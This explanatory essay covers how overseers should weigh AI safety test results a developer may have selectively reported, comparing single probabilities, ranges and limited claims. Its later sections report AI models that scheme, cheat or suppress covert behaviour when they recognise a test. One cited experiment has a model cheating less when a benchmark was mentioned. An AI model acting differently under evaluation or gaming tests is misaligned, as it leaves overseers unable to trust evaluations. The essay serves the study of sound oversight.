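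Suppose the developer in the ten-test example decides in advance whether to discard failures, and the penalty for getting caught is five times the value of approval. It will discard them if it thinks the chance of getting caught is below 20 percent. If the overseer thinks the developer's estimate of that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 percent, the probability that the developer discards failures is 0.4, so τ is 0.6 and the posterior is 0.65. Doubling the penalty would raise τ to 0.8 and the posterior to 0.77. These inputs are invented, but a regulator may know something about audits and penalties and can change the inputs accordingly.

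### What readers do without the calculation

Putting a number on suspicion would matter less if people corrected for missing evidence by instinct. Experiments suggest that many don't.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had a computer draw six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and paid participants to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach three. Participants knew this rule and had passed a quiz on it.

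In one task the first number was 150, and participants who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, which makes the best estimate 110. The naive answer, the average of the visible numbers, is 130. The 74 participants in this condition gave a mean answer of 119.4, while a control group of 38, who saw a 70 in place of each missing number, gave 109.8. Across all the tasks, the first group's answers averaged about halfway between the correct answer and the naive one, partly because many participants made either the full correction or none. An on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers cut the error by about half, but telling participants the true answer after each round did not help.

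Those participants knew the selection rule. *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) compared people who knew the rule with people who did not. A computer filled an urn so that 10, 40 or 60 percent of the balls were red, with each share equally likely. It drew five balls at a time and showed every red one but only about one in ten of the blue ones. The 62 participants who knew this guessed "60 percent" in 31.3 percent of rounds, close to the true rate of one third. Another 62, who knew only that some draws were missing, guessed it in 53.1 percent of rounds. A third group, who heard nothing about missing draws, guessed it in 56.6 percent. All three groups were about equally confident.

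The middle group was in the same position as the overseer, and its members mostly reasoned as if no evidence were missing. An overseer who did the same with the ten passes would answer 0.99. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that people understand selection well enough but simplify when they can't tell what form it takes. Writing down a τ makes that simplification harder, because a reader who wants to answer 0.99 has to claim to trust the reporter almost completely.

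Neglect of this kind also undermines unravelling, because a reporter has no reason to disclose poor results to readers who do not treat silence as a bad sign. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also reports strong selection neglect in an investment game.

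### Combining probabilities in a safety case

A decision about an AI system usually depends on many claims, and single probabilities are easy to combine. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment's conclusion is that people could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. That conclusion depends on all seven of the fragment's components.

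If the seven components are independent and each has probability *p*, the conclusion has probability *p*^7, so *p* has to be about 0.993 for the conclusion to reach 0.95. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gives nearly the same answer because seven doubts of 0.7 percent total about 5 percent. With weaker illustrative inputs, such as 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence behind the three main claims, multiplication gives the conclusion a probability of 0.2, and the cautious method gives a lower bound of 0.

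Someone who described all seven components as "very likely" might not notice how little support that gives the conclusion. The arithmetic also shows how much depends on the reporter's honesty. In the testing example, the overseer needs a τ of at least 0.974 to reach a posterior of 0.95, even with only one hypothesis and nothing else in doubt.

Barrett and colleagues are cautious about their calculation, which requires every component to hold, whereas a real case might have several separate lines of evidence for the same claim. They found it difficult to produce credible numbers, although the attempt improved the argument. They also repeat a warning from Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method they used, to treat absolute probabilities with caution and use them mainly for less critical systems.

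### Why a rational belief might have to be sharp

The arguments so far are that single numbers are useful. Some philosophers and statisticians go further and hold that a rational person always has "sharp" beliefs, meaning a single probability for each hypothesis.

One argument derives a single probability from choices between bets. An overseer can win the same prize by betting either that the system is safe or that a ball drawn from an urn of a hundred will be white. With one white ball they would presumably bet on the system, and with a hundred they would bet on the urn. If they can rank the two bets for every number of white balls in between, they will switch at some number, and the proportion of white balls at that point is their probability that the system is safe. Leonard Savage's decision theory of 1954 assumes that a rational person can always rank their options. The philosopher Adam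 Elga argues that an overseer who can't, and has a range of probabilities instead, could turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit. One reply is that an overseer forced to choose will name some switching point, but their evidence may not support it over nearby ones.

A second argument concerns consistency. If an overseer would approve the system on learning that the log was complete, and would also approve it on learning that the reporter had selected the results, they should approve it without knowing which. Noor and Yang show that an agent who breaks a rule of this kind can be exploited. A bookmaker can charge the agent a small fee to swap one bet for another, then reveal whether the results were selected and let the agent swap back, so that the agent holds the original bet and has lost the fee. To avoid this, the agent must keep the same τ and the same alternative for everything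 a given source might announce. This is a good reason to average consistently, but it doesn't show that beliefs should be sharp, because Noor and Yang assume that they are.

Defenders of a single probability can answer the complaint that it conceals ignorance by pointing to the mixture behind it. At τ = 0.5 the posterior is 0.61, and the overseer can add that an audit of the developer's files would have a 23 percent chance of raising it to 0.99 and would otherwise lower it to 0.5. At τ = 0.9 the chance of reaching 0.99 is 73 percent. These figures help the overseer decide whether the audit is worth paying for. A range from 0.5 to 0.99 gives the same two possible results but doesn't show how likely each one is.

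### Where the weights come from

The weak point is τ, because lowering it from 0.99 to 0.5 reduces the posterior from 0.97 to 0.61, and nobody has measured how often AI developers leave out failures. Two honest overseers could choose those two values and have no evidence to settle their disagreement. Barrett and colleagues suggest producing such numbers by having language models play a panel of experts who estimate a probability and revise it after seeing one another's reasoning. That could make the estimate easier to reproduce, but a panel can also make the same mistake every time.

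The choice of alternative matters just as much. If the suspected reporter could run only twelve tests, and would show ten passes whenever it had at least ten, the posterior rises from 0.61 to 0.95 with τ still at 0.5. An overseer who reports either number without describing the alternative leaves out most of what a reader would need to disagree.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that a full Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence is very hard even in principle. He considers a listener who believes the speaker is honest, gives some probability to every method of choosing statements that a computer program could follow, and never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. No computer program can calculate all of this listener's beliefs. This is true even if one of the listener's hypotheses is a perfect model of the speaker, because working out what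 a statement implies can require knowing everything the speaker would go on to say. An overseer who considers two selection rules avoids this problem only by ignoring all the other rules. The 0.86 is correct for a simple model of the reporter, and the overseer still has to judge whether that model is good enough.

Defenders of a single number can reply that a range also needs unmeasured inputs. The range from 0.5 to 0.99 assumes that unlimited searching is the worst thing the developer might have done. Suppose the developer publishes the full log whenever its system is safe, and a list of ten passes only when it is not. The list would then prove that the system is unsafe, and an overseer who could not rule out this reporting rule would have to report a range from 0 to 0.99. A range also does not reflect how likely each possible rule is. If the overseer thinks there is one chance in a thousand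 that the developer searched for passes, the single posterior is still about 0.99, but the range still starts at 0.5.

Even so, the range requires less of the overseer. They have to decide which selection rules to exclude, but they do not have to assign a probability to each of the others. A disagreement about those probabilities moved the answer from 0.97 to 0.61.

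## The case for a range over possible selection rules

When overseers disagree about how far to trust a reporter, advocates of ranges would have them leave that question open, calculate the posterior under every selection rule they can't exclude, and report the lowest and highest results. In their view, choosing any single number in between would require information that nobody has.

An overseer who tries to be neutral by treating all the possible rules equally still has to guess, because there are many ways to do that and they give different posteriors. Equal weights on full reporting and unlimited searching give a posterior of 0.61. Suppose instead that the reporter ran a fixed number of tests and showed ten passes whenever it had at least ten. The posterior is then 0.95 if every number of tests from 10 to 12 is equally likely, and 0.70 if every number from 10 to 20 is.

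### Credal sets and betting prices

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that together represent someone's beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who introduced the term, thought a person could refuse to name a number without being confused about their own opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he held that on some evidence "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

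Levi also wanted a credal set to include every weighted average of its members, because each average is a possible way to settle the conflict between them. In the testing example, Noor and Yang's mixtures of trust and suspicion are the weighted averages of "the reporter disclosed everything" and "the reporter searched for passes". The range from 0.5 to 0.99 therefore contains the answer for every degree of trust from 0 to 1.

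The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book made "imprecise probability" the usual name for the field, explained the two ends of a range as prices. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if the system is safe. The *lower probability* of safety is the price below which the overseer would buy the ticket, and the *upper probability* is the price above which they would sell it. For someone with a single probability, the two prices are the same. An overseer with a range from 0.5 to 0.99 would buy below 50 cents, sell above 99 cents, and do neither at prices in between.

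Some theorists think the set contains the candidates for a single correct distribution. Others, including Walley's followers, do not assume that a correct one exists. An overseer can usually take the first view of selection rules, because the reporter followed some rule, even if nobody else knows what it was.

### Trying every selection rule

A method for calculating such ranges comes from De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*. Adapted to an overseer and a reporter, it has four steps:

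1. List the possible states of the world, with a prior probability for each.
2. For each state, list every report the reporter could make in it.
3. Allow every selection rule that picks from those lists, including rules that pick at random with any odds.
4. Apply Bayes' rule under each selection rule, and report the lowest and highest posterior.

If the prior is also in doubt, the last step covers every prior in the set as well.

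Their opening example is a medical test that is never wrong. One patient in a hundred has the disease. A particular patient's result is missing, and it is tempting to conclude that the patient is healthy with probability 0.99, as if nothing had happened. But this depends on why results go missing. If a positive result goes missing with probability *a* and a negative one with probability *b*, then

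probability of no disease = 0.99*b* ÷ (0.99*b* + 0.01*a*)

When *a* and *b* are equal, the answer is 0.99. If the clinic loses every positive result and one negative result in a hundred, the answer is about 0.5. If only positive results go missing, the patient certainly has the disease, and if only negative results do, the patient is certainly healthy. Someone who knows nothing about *a* and *b* therefore has to report a range from 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon see no way to avoid this except to find out how the test produces missing values.

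The Monty Hall puzzle gives a narrower range. A car is behind one of three doors, with equal probability, and there are goats behind the other two. The player picks door 1. The host, Monty, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 3, he had to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others. Call the probability that he would then open door 2 *q*. Bayes' rule gives

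probability that the car is behind door 1 = *q* ÷ (1 + *q*)

The familiar answer of 1/3 assumes that Monty chooses at random, so that *q* is 1/2, but people usually tell the puzzle without specifying this. If he never opens door 2 when he has a choice, *q* is 0 and the car must be behind door 3. If he always does, *q* is 1 and the two remaining doors are equally likely. The probability for the chosen door therefore goes from exactly 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2. It would have widened in the same way if Monty had opened door 3, so the player could have known in advance that it would widen. Philosophers call this *dilation*, and some regard it as an objection to using ranges.

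The wider range is still useful to the player, because switching is never worse than staying. De Cooman and Zaffalon conclude that the player should accept any payment, however small, to switch. This no longer holds if Monty is also allowed to open no door. He might then open door 2 only when the car is behind door 1, to lure the player away from it, or only when the car is behind door 3. The probability range for the chosen door becomes 0 to 1, and the player has no reason to prefer either door.

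De Cooman and Zaffalon prove a general version of this. If the reporter did not have to make a particular report in any state of the world, and the overseer knows nothing about the selection rule, the report only rules out the states that contradict it. The posterior probability of anything the report leaves open can be anywhere from 0 to 1, whatever the prior. An AI developer who is free to publish nothing is in the same position as a host who can leave every door closed.

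One advantage of reporting a range is that learning more about the selection rule can narrow the answer but not contradict it, as long as the set of allowed rules included the true one. Someone who learns more about how Monty chooses will get a narrower range or a single number, and either will lie inside the original range. A single probability has no such guarantee. An overseer who reports 0.86 and then learns that the developer searched for passes has to move to 0.5.

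### When ordinary updating is correct

People usually update by taking a report at face value and ruling out whatever it contradicts. This gives the right answer under a condition that statisticians call *coarsening at random*. The reporter knows the exact state and gives a coarser description of it, such as "the car is not behind door 2". The condition holds if the reporter is equally likely to give this description in every state where it would be true. In the medical example, this means *a* equals *b*.

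The condition holds automatically if the possible reports never overlap. For example, a digital voltmeter that rounds up to the next millivolt shows 12 for every voltage above 11 and up to 12 millivolts, and it can't show anything else for those voltages. We can therefore conclude from the reading only that the voltage is in that interval. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed only when the possible reports never overlap.

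When reports overlap, coarsening at random can be impossible to satisfy. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a die and announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", tossing a coin to decide when both are true. A listener who hears the first announcement and takes it at face value gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. The correct probability of a 3 is 1/6, because a 3 leads to that announcement only half the time, while a 1 always does. Replacing the coin with a different rule would not help. Coarsening at random would require a 3 to always lead to the first announcement, because a 1 does, and to always lead to the second, because a 6 does, but only one announcement is made per roll.

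Grünwald and Halpern find the same conflict in Monty Hall and in many similar cases, which is why they think the condition rarely holds. They also explain why statisticians still use it so often. The condition holds when someone picks a sensor by lottery, without regard to the state of the world, and then reports exactly what that sensor shows. Some medical studies lose data in roughly this way, and an overseer can make the condition hold by picking the tests by lottery and seeing every result. This justification doesn't cover a developer who looks at the results before deciding which ones to publish.

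An overseer can't tell from the reports alone whether they were coarsened at random. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of reports is compatible with coarsening at random, though in some cases only if states that everyone had thought possible have zero probability. De Cooman and Zaffalon conclude that when the selection rule is unknown, taking reports at face value is justified only in trivial cases like the voltmeter, where the state determines the report.

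### The ten passes again

Suppose the reporter runs *n* tests and shows ten passes whenever at least ten tests pass. The pass rates are still 0.95 and 0.60, and the prior is still 0.5.

| Tests run (*n*) | Chance of this report if safe | Chance of this report if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Posterior that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.083 | 12 | 0.92 |
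| 15 | nearly 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 20 | nearly 1 | 0.87 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

An overseer who knows only that the reporter ran between 10 and 20 tests can report a range from 0.53 to 0.99 without deciding whether 12 tests are more likely than 15. Including the sceptical prior of 0.1 widens the range to between 0.11 and 0.99.

Even two or three extra tests, far short of an unlimited search, greatly weaken the evidence from ten passes. A safe system was already likely to pass ten out of ten, so extra attempts add little to its chance of getting ten passes. For an unsafe system, having 15 attempts instead of ten raises that chance from less than 1 percent to 40 percent.

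These figures still assume a particular selection rule. A reporter that ran 12 tests might instead show every pass. Showing ten passes would then mean that two tests had failed, and the posterior would be 0.61. With 15 tests, it would mean five failures, and the posterior would be 0.003. At the other extreme, a reporter might publish its list of ten only when all 12 tests had passed, which would put the posterior at 0.996. So if the overseer knows that there were 12 tests but not how the reporter chose which results to show, the posterior ranges from 0.61 to 0.996, which includes the 0.92 in the table.

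Even this assumes that the reporter's choice depends only on the test results. A developer that knows from other evidence whether its system is safe could publish the list only for unsafe systems, which makes the lower limit 0, or only for safe ones, which makes the upper limit 1. An overseer who places no restriction on the selection rule therefore learns nothing from the ten passes and has to report a range from 0 to 1, as with the missing medical test.

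A range is therefore incomplete unless the report states which selection rules the range covers. Readers can evaluate "0.53 to 0.99" only if they know the assumptions behind it, for example, that the developer ran at most 20 tests and showed ten passes whenever it could. They can then object that the developer probably ran more than 20.

The overseer must also apply each rule consistently. Halpern and Pucella, in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, show what can go wrong otherwise. In their example, a coin belongs to either Alice or Bob. Bob's coin is fair. Alice's is either double-headed or lands heads three times in four, and nobody knows which. The coin lands heads. If Alice's coin were certainly double-headed, this would support "it is Alice's coin" with a weight of 2/3, where 1/2 means no support either way. Treating Alice's two possible coins as separate hypotheses and adding their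 weights raises the support to 7/9. Uncertainty about her coin makes the evidence for Alice look stronger, because splitting the hypothesis gave her two shares out of three before the toss. Halpern and Pucella instead calculate the weight separately for each coin Alice might have, and report the range from 3/5 to 2/3.

They add that unknowns can be linked. We may not know whether a robot's distance sensor came from a good factory or a bad one, but the answer is the same for every reading it takes. Similarly, if one developer reports ten passes for one system and five for another, its selection habits probably apply to both. The ranges overlap, with 0.5 to 0.99 for the first system and 0.5 to 0.91 for the second. But if the developer reported everything, the first system is more likely to be safe, and if it searched for passes, the two are equally likely to be safe. An overseer who compares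 only the ranges will miss that the second system is never more likely to be safe than the first.

### Treating only part of the evidence as selected

Assuming the worst about every missing result can be excessive, because some results go missing when servers crash or contractors lose files. Zaffalon and Miranda (2014), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, describe coarsening at random as the most optimistic approach to missing information and De Cooman and Zaffalon's rule as the most pessimistic. Their own rule combines the two. The user divides the missing information into a part missing at random and a part missing for unknown reasons, ignores the first, tries every possible value for the second, and reports the lowest and highest results.

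Zaffalon and Miranda illustrate this with a medical diagnosis that depends on seven yes-or-no facts about a patient, five of which are missing. The older rule requires trying all 32 combinations of the missing facts. If three of the five went missing at random, the new rule requires trying only the four combinations of the other two. If the doctor also knows that only two of those four make sense, the new rule can exclude the rest.

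Suppose the developer ran 12 tests and the results of two are missing, leaving the ten passes. Under the older rule, the overseer considers two passes, one pass and one failure, and two failures, which gives a posterior range from 0.61 to 0.996. Now suppose the overseer learns that one of the missing results was lost in a server crash that had nothing to do with how the system performed. The range is then much narrower, from 0.93 if the other missing result was a failure to 0.99 if it was a pass.

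The rule requires that the random losses and the unexplained ones do not affect each other. That may be hard to establish if the developer reports which tests crashed, because it could relabel a failure as a crash and so move it into the category that the overseer ignores. The overseer would want the crash logs, or some other evidence that the developer doesn't control.

### How much would have to be missing?

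Another way to handle unknown selection is to estimate how much of it would be needed to overturn a conclusion. Statisticians have developed this idea as *worst-case deletion*, which means finding the smallest number of data points whose removal would reverse a result. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied it to the votes on Chatbot Arena in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

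The researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the score gap between two closely ranked models. They then removed the votes that contributed most and recalculated the ranking exactly, so every reversal they report is real, although the method can miss others.

Removing two votes out of 57,477, or 0.003 percent, changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes changed the top model on a leaderboard that compares models on images, and removing 18 of 10,501 did so on one for web development. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much less sensitive to removed votes, and changing its top model took removing 92 of 3,355.

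None of this shows that anyone tampered with the votes. Two nearly equal models can easily swap places, and readers who only want to know whether a model is among the best don't need to care which is first. But readers can learn something from a statement such as "two votes would reverse this" that they can't learn from the usual margin of error. Huang and colleagues found that rankings remained sensitive even when they used the Arena's own confidence intervals to decide which models were ahead.

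An overseer with ten passes has the opposite problem, because the worry is about the missing results. They can ask how many hidden failures would reverse the conclusion. Since a full log with three failures would count against safety, the overseer could report that the evidence favours safety unless the developer left out three or more failures. This requires no opinion about the developer's honesty, and a reader who knows something about the developer can judge whether three is a lot.

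### Who argues for ranges in AI

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) is a brief on how experts should express AI risk, published in May 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. It describes a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The die could have between one and four stars, so the probability of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure the "Belief" in a star and the upper figure its "Plausibility". The difference between them is due to ignorance of the hidden faces. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones would instead give a single probability of 1/3.

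If somebody chose which faces of the die to reveal, we no longer have any reason to think that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, and the estimate of 1/3 loses its support. The bounds of 1/6 and 4/6 are still correct, no matter who chose the faces or why.

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If the two answers add up to less than 100 percent, the remainder is ignorance. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25. This might mean 25 percent support for extinction happening, 75 percent against and no ignorance. It might also mean 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against and 99.6 percent ignorance. The ratio of support is the same in both cases, but a policymaker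 would probably want to know which one applies.

Belief and Plausibility, which come from a theory developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, are not always limits on a probability. For a single body of evidence, some credal set always has lowest probabilities that match the Beliefs. Combining experts who disagree is harder. Lohn takes two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.15 and 0.20 and have no ignorance. One standard combination rule gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn counts this as an important shortcoming and also warns that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities than at estimating Belief and Plausibility. An overseer who tries each selection rule in turn does not have to choose a combination rule.

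*Imprecise Probability I*, a blog post on credal sets, offers a more defensive reason for ranges. Traders who quote prices for a company's shares widen the gap between their buying and selling prices before the company announces its earnings, because the people trading with them may know something they don't. The post treats the gap between lower and upper probability as a measure of how adversarial a situation is, and includes selective reporting among its examples.

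In the ten-pass example, suppose an overseer with a single probability of 0.86 will buy or sell the $1 safety ticket at 86 cents, and the developer knows how it chose the results. If the developer searched for passes, the ticket is worth 50 cents given that information, so the developer sells it to the overseer. If the developer reported everything, the ticket is worth 99 cents, so the developer buys it. The overseer loses on average either way. An overseer who buys only below 50 cents and sells only above 99 cents can't lose on average in either case, but will hardly ever trade. That may suit a trader, but a regulator has to approve or reject a system.

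The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni makes a more general argument, mainly about questions such as whether pausing AI development would make a global catastrophe less likely. In his view, the evidence and sound principles of reasoning, such as a preference for simpler explanations, can narrow an estimate only so far. Narrowing it further means favouring one way of weighing the evidence over another for no reason. Saying "0.55, if you force me to pick" doesn't show that someone believes the probability is 0.55. Averaging over the possible weightings doesn't help if the person is just as unsure how much each weighting should count.

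DiGiovanni also describes how a range responds to new evidence differently from a best guess. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Suppose someone thinks a pause is exactly as likely to reduce the risk as to increase it, and then learns that the number of signatures has reached 40,000. If they give the signatories any weight, they should now lean towards a pause. Someone whose probability that a pause would reduce the risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65 would raise the whole range slightly and still have no settled view. The second response seems more reasonable to DiGiovanni when the original uncertainty was much larger than the new evidence.

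Defenders of single numbers reply that skilled forecasters do much better than chance on hard geopolitical questions when they give precise probabilities. DiGiovanni accepts this as evidence for precision in that field, but doubts how far it applies to fields where nobody has a track record. An overseer could build a track record by guessing how many failures each developer had left out and comparing the guesses with later audits. With enough of those comparisons, a single degree of trust would no longer be arbitrary.

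### Aren't the limits arbitrary too?

If 0.55 is arbitrary, a critic can say the same about 0.45 and 0.65, since there is no clear reason to choose them over 0.42 and 0.66. Someone who objects to inventing a single number still has to invent both ends of the range.

DiGiovanni concedes that the limits are imprecise and doubts that any formal model could capture a vague state of mind exactly. The reply is that having to make some choices arbitrarily does not justify making all of them arbitrarily. A range from 0.45 to 0.65 still accurately conveys that a person has no settled view on whether the probability is above one half, and that it would take less evidence to convince them that it is above than that it is below. Both points would survive a slight change in the limits, but replacing the range with 0.55 would hide the lack of a settled view.

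That reply is fairly persuasive for vague opinions about the distant future, but overseers can often give a better one. The limits in the table come from particular selection rules, and whether the developer ran more than 12 tests is a question of fact. Two overseers who disagree about the lower limit can look for computing records or ask the staff who ran the tests. If they disagree about whether to trust the developer 80 or 90 percent, it is much less clear what to look for.

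But overseers rarely have enough evidence to exclude a selection rule completely, so they usually have to decide whether a rule is unlikely enough to leave out. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that people should rate the reliability of each probability distribution and keep only those above some threshold, which could depend on the circumstances. Someone then has to choose the threshold, and the range can be very sensitive to it. Suppose an overseer is sure that the developer ran at most 12 tests, apart from a remote chance that it searched without limit. The overseer will report 0.92 to 0.99 if they leave out the unlimited search and 0.5 to 0.99 if they include it. They can make this choice visible by reporting the narrower range and stating that it excludes an unlimited search.

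## The case for a limited claim instead of a probability

An overseer who reports a range has to decide which selection rules to leave out. Some researchers would have evaluators avoid this decision by assigning no probability to safety and reporting only the claim that the evidence supports, with the conditions that produced the evidence. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper about AI systems already in use, such as automated cars, proposes that evaluators ask which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with which assumptions, instead of what score the system achieved.

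In the testing example, such a claim could be "the developer showed us ten passes, and we do not know how many tests it ran". This is true whatever rule the developer used to select the results. If the overseer knew that the log was complete, they could add that the system's failure rate on tests like these is below 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Neither statement is about how the system behaves outside the tests.

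### Behaviour in tests and in ordinary use

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give this view a detailed form. They start from a particular behaviour, such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. An auditor gives the model the same tasks in settings that look like tests and in settings that look like deployment, meaning ordinary use. Then

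Evaluation Differential = rate in test-like settings − rate in deployment-like settings

Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model could have a large one for scheming and none for coding skill. The definition requires only that the model behave differently, whether or not it recognises a test. The auditor has to score both settings the same way, because a stricter judge in one would look like a change in the model's behaviour.

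An average score cannot reveal the differential. Suppose half the settings in an evaluation are test-like and half are deployment-like. One model refuses every harmful request in the test-like half and none in the other. A second model refuses half the requests in each. Both score 50 percent, but the differential is 100 points for the first model and zero for the second. Running more tests would not help unless the results for the two halves were reported separately. If every setting in the evaluation looks like a test, there are no deployment-like results to report.

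Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into four classes, according to what the differential does to them:

| Class | Typical claim | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "The model can do this" | It stands for the tested conditions |
| ED-degraded | "The model does this in 5 percent of cases" | The result limits the plausible rate in deployment but does not fix it |
| ED-inverted | "The model does this in at most 10 percent of cases", when the differential implies more | The auditor withdraws it for deployment |
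| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the differential | The auditor treats it as weakened and names the evidence that would settle it |

In their worked case, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and the developer claims that it schemes in at most 10 percent of cases in deployment. If other evidence puts the differential at about −20 points, because the model suppresses scheming in tests, the deployment rate is about 5 − (−20) = 25 percent. The model meets the limit in testing but exceeds it in deployment, so the claim is ED-inverted. Any differential below −5 points would have the same result.

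The same arithmetic applies to an unsafe system that passes 95 percent of the tests it recognises and 60 percent of those it does not. If it recognises every test and never mistakes ordinary use for one, it behaves well 35 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment. Its test results would then support a claim that it behaves well at least 90 percent of the time in deployment, when the true figure is 60 percent. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 27 percentage points less often when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. This is a rough estimate of the gap for one task, and the true gap could be larger because the model may also have suspected a test when the prompt did not mention one.

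But the 25 percent in the worked case is an ordinary estimate of the rate in deployment. An evaluator who knows the differential can report that rate. The limited claim therefore matters most when nobody has measured the differential, as was true in all the public cases Vishwarupe and colleagues examined.

### What a TRACE audit reports

Their audit procedure is called TRACE, short for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation. The auditor goes through five steps:

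1. Copy out the developer's claim word for word, and specify the behaviour, the scoring method, which direction is safer and any limit.
2. Construct the test-like and deployment-like settings, and check whether independent raters can tell them apart. If no defensible version of deployment exists, the audit stops and the claim is ED-undetermined.
3. Collect the available evidence that the model recognises tests, from its behaviour, its statements and, if the developer gives access, its internal activity.
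4. Repeat the tasks in deployment-like settings on the same version of the model, then remove suspected cues one at a time to find out which ones matter.
5. Classify the claim and rewrite it.

The resulting report puts the original and restricted claims side by side and gives the reason they differ. It also includes the estimated differential with its uncertainty, how the auditor constructed the settings, which cases they excluded, and what share of the original tests they repeated.

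Vishwarupe and colleagues apply the procedure to published work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, who trained models to scheme less. Covert behaviour fell in tests, but the models also became more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose again. The restricted claim is that training reduced covert behaviour under the reported test conditions, but that this result alone cannot establish a lasting reduction in deployment. This claim is more informative than a verdict of "safe" or "unknown".

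So far the procedure has only been an exercise on public reports, and its weak point is the choice of deployment-like settings. A developer who chooses them alone can pick ones where the model behaves well, which brings the selection problem back. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want outsiders to be able to contest the settings. They also warn that developers may reword their claims until one survives the audit. A model may also detect that the repeated tasks are another test, in which case the measured differential would be close to zero for the models that are best at detecting tests.

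### Error rates that hold for any prior

Statisticians have a much older way to make a limited claim. They fix the test and the decision rule in advance and guarantee how often the rule will go wrong. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson doubted that a test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence about whether one particular hypothesis is true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep errors rare in the long run. In a companion paper, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori* (1933), they asked which statements based on the data would stay the same whatever the prior probabilities.

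Suppose the overseer announces beforehand that the system will take exactly ten tests and be approved only if it passes all of them. An unsafe system passes each test with probability 0.60, so this rule approves it 0.6 percent of the time. The rule also rejects 40 percent of safe systems. If the overseer requires only nine passes, it rejects only 9 percent of safe systems but approves 4.6 percent of unsafe ones. These rates don't depend on whether the overseer trusts the developer.

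The guarantee does not mean that 99.4 percent of approved systems are safe. If developers submit 9,900 unsafe systems and 100 safe ones, the stricter rule will approve about 60 of each, so half the approved systems will be unsafe. To know what share of approvals are mistakes, the overseer still needs the prior probability that a submitted system is unsafe.

The guarantee also holds only if the developer ran the ten tests in the rule and no others, because extra attempts make an unsafe system much more likely to get ten passes.

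However, the number of tests does not have to be fixed in advance. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) developed rules for deciding after each result whether to continue. In the testing example, the overseer updates the likelihood ratio after each result and approves the system if the ratio reaches 100. For an unsafe system, the chance of this happening is at most 1 in 100, however long the testing goes on. Eleven straight passes are enough for approval, but with one failure the system needs fifteen passes. A developer can therefore stop testing when the results look best without raising that chance above 1 in 100, as long as the log is complete. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that Wald's tests need the fewest observations on average among tests with error rates at least as low.

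*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this to audits in which each question can depend on the earlier answers. The auditor keeps a score. If the hypothesis under test is true, the score averages at most 1 no matter when the auditor stops, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. The auditor can use earlier answers to look for weaknesses, which a fixed list of questions would not allow.

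These guarantees fail if the developer can discard a log and start again. If the developer makes fifty separate attempts to pass a rule with a 1 percent error rate and reports only the best, the chance of approving an unsafe system can be as high as 40 percent. The overseer needs to know that there was only one log, but cannot tell from the log itself whether the developer selected it from several.

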